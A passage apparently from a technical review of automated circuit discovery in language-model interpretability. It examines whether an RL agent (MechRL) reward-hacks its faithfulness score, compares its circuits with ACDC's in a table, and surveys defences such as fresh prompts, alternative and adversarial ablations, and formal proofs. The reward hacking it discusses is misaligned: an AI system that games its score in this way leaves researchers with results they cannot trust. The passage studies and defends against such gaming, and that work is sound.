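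In reinforcement learning, reward hacking means that an agent earns its reward without doing what the designer wanted. Khadka found no sign of it in three checks on the seven new behaviours. The circuits contained nearly all the components that people had named, ablating the circuits left faithfulness between −0.05 and 0.04, and random circuits of the same size had a faithfulness of 0.00.

### What the three checks leave open

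The agent searches only 3,000 of the network's roughly 32,000 edges. EAP-IG chooses these candidates by estimating each edge's effect from gradients. If EAP-IG drops an edge that the model needs, the agent can't restore it. The reward doesn't reflect the loss either, because its target is whatever the remaining candidates can achieve. Khadka left out induction, the continuation of repeated sequences, because it would have needed about 16,000 candidates. The method has therefore not been tested on the kind of behaviour where its first step is known to fail.

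Khadka shows that the agent does more than copy EAP-IG's ranking. Its circuits were at least as faithful as the same number of top-ranked edges on nine of ten behaviours. Between 30% and 50% of their edges came from further down the ranking, and deleting those edges lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten. This is good evidence that the agent learned to raise its reward, but faithfulness is part of that reward, so the results can't show that the reward identifies the right circuit.

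Khadka points out that the components people named are independent of the reward. But circuits this large contain most components anyway, and the human researchers also relied heavily on ablation and patching. A component that such experiments tend to miss could be absent from both the researchers' list and the agent's circuit, and the circuit would still get a perfect score on this check.

None of the checks tests for unnecessary edges. The table compares the agent's circuits, after the extra training, with the smallest circuits ACDC found at a faithfulness of 0.9 or more. On capital cities, ACDC never reached 0.9, so the table gives ACDC's best result.

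| Behaviour | Agent's edges | Faithfulness | ACDC's edges | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronouns | 390 | 0.99 | 67 | 0.94 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 440 | 0.94 | 163 | 0.91 |
| Acronyms | 445 | 0.96 | 103 | 0.94 |
| Simple syllogism | 290 | 0.92 | 108 | 0.93 |
| Opposite syllogism | 700 | 0.94 | 155 | 0.92 |
| Capital cities | 650 | 0.89 | 113 | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice | 700 | 0.93 | 217 | 0.94 |

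On the simple syllogism and the multiple-choice questions, ACDC finds a smaller and slightly more faithful circuit than the agent does. Khadka acknowledges this and presents the agent as a reusable search procedure that doesn't find minimal circuits.

The result on the opposite syllogism may reflect context distortion. All 3,000 candidate edges together have a faithfulness of 0.92, which Khadka treats as the maximum for any circuit drawn from them. Yet the agent got 0.94 by deleting 2,300 of them, so some of the deleted edges must have been making the output less like the model's. Edges outside the 3,000 may normally offset that effect, in which case the agent was rewarded for removing edges that the intact model uses.

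The checks' larger weakness is that they compare the agent's circuit with very bad alternatives, such as a random circuit or what remains after ablation. In the search results Geng and colleagues compared, most misrankings under resampling were between two fairly good circuits. An agent could pass all three checks and still have learned to choose the wrong one of two plausible circuits.

### Defences

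The easiest safeguard is to score circuits again on fresh prompts, which helps catch those that scored well by chance. MechRL could benefit from this, since it keeps the most faithful of sixteen attempts and has only twenty prompt pairs for each behaviour. But fresh prompts don't correct a score that is consistently wrong. The 100 misrankings that Geng and colleagues tried to repair had all persisted on a second set of prompts.

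*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses a harder test. It takes a circuit found on one version of a task, tests it on prompts from another version and compares it with a circuit found on that version. It also estimates how much faithfulness varies when only the sample of prompts changes, so that noise isn't mistaken for failure. On a version of one task with boxes of two colours, that noise was about 122 percentage points, because the fully ablated model scored almost the same as the intact one and the faithfulness calculation divided by a number close to zero. A search that used raw faithfulness there would choose circuits more or less at random.

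A second defence is to test the circuit with an ablation that the search didn't use. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports results for several ablation methods instead of just one. It also varies the partner prompt, using paraphrases and distractions that shouldn't change the answer and swaps of names or roles that should. A circuit that scores well only with the replacement values used to select it should do badly on at least some of these tests.

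When ablations disagree, however, it isn't obvious which score to trust. Geng and colleagues found that mean ablation ranked an edited circuit with lower Q above the IOI reference in 33.9% of comparisons, while zero ablation did so in only 3.9%. On Greater-Than, the rates were 1.7% for mean ablation and 55.6% for zero ablation. Disagreement between ablations is therefore a reason to investigate further, and a search that averaged their scores would hide it.

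The test also has to run the circuit that the search found. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that most studies keep every outgoing connection of the selected components. This can make a circuit look better than it is, because its components can use connections that the search never identified. For example, one InterpBench circuit grows from 30 edges to 587 when its components keep all their outgoing connections.

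Comparing a circuit with random circuits of equal size is a useful minimum test. Shi and colleagues call this an easier but important version of their test, and suggest making it harder by using larger random circuits. They also compared the damage from removing a published circuit with that from removing a random one. All four circuits from trained models mattered more than random circuits drawn from the rest of the network, but the Docstring circuit no longer mattered more when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model.

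For a search that starts from a shortlist of edges, beating random circuits from the whole network is too easy a test. A random set of 500 of GPT-2 small's edges would contain only about 47 of MechRL's 3,000 candidates. Random sets drawn from the candidates would be a fairer comparison, and copies of the winning circuit with a few edges swapped would be a harder one. Such copies can show whether the score responds to small amounts of damage, but confirming that the swaps damaged the circuit requires a separate measure.

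The most demanding option is to choose the ablation adversarially, by searching for replacement values that make the circuit fail. After testing published circuits this way, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest building this worst-case measure into a search. A modest version is feasible with 59 independent samples, because the largest error among them is an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. This bound assumes the circuit was chosen beforehand, so a search that used those samples to choose a circuit would need new ones to check it.

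The proofs that Hadad and colleagues use cover every replacement value in a given range, so a circuit can't pass by suiting one particular set of values. This makes them the most direct defence against the kind of gaming that context distortion allows, but also by far the slowest. An average search on small photographs took 90 minutes, compared with a fraction of a second for ordinary ablation, and the verifiers can't yet handle a language model.

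Adversarial ablation also changes which circuit the search returns. If a component works only when it receives a normal signal from outside the circuit, the worst replacement for that signal will break it, so the search has to add the signal's source to the circuit. Geng and colleagues similarly suggest that future methods should represent the supporting signals a circuit depends on and test whether their sources belong in it. The resulting circuit may be larger and harder to understand.
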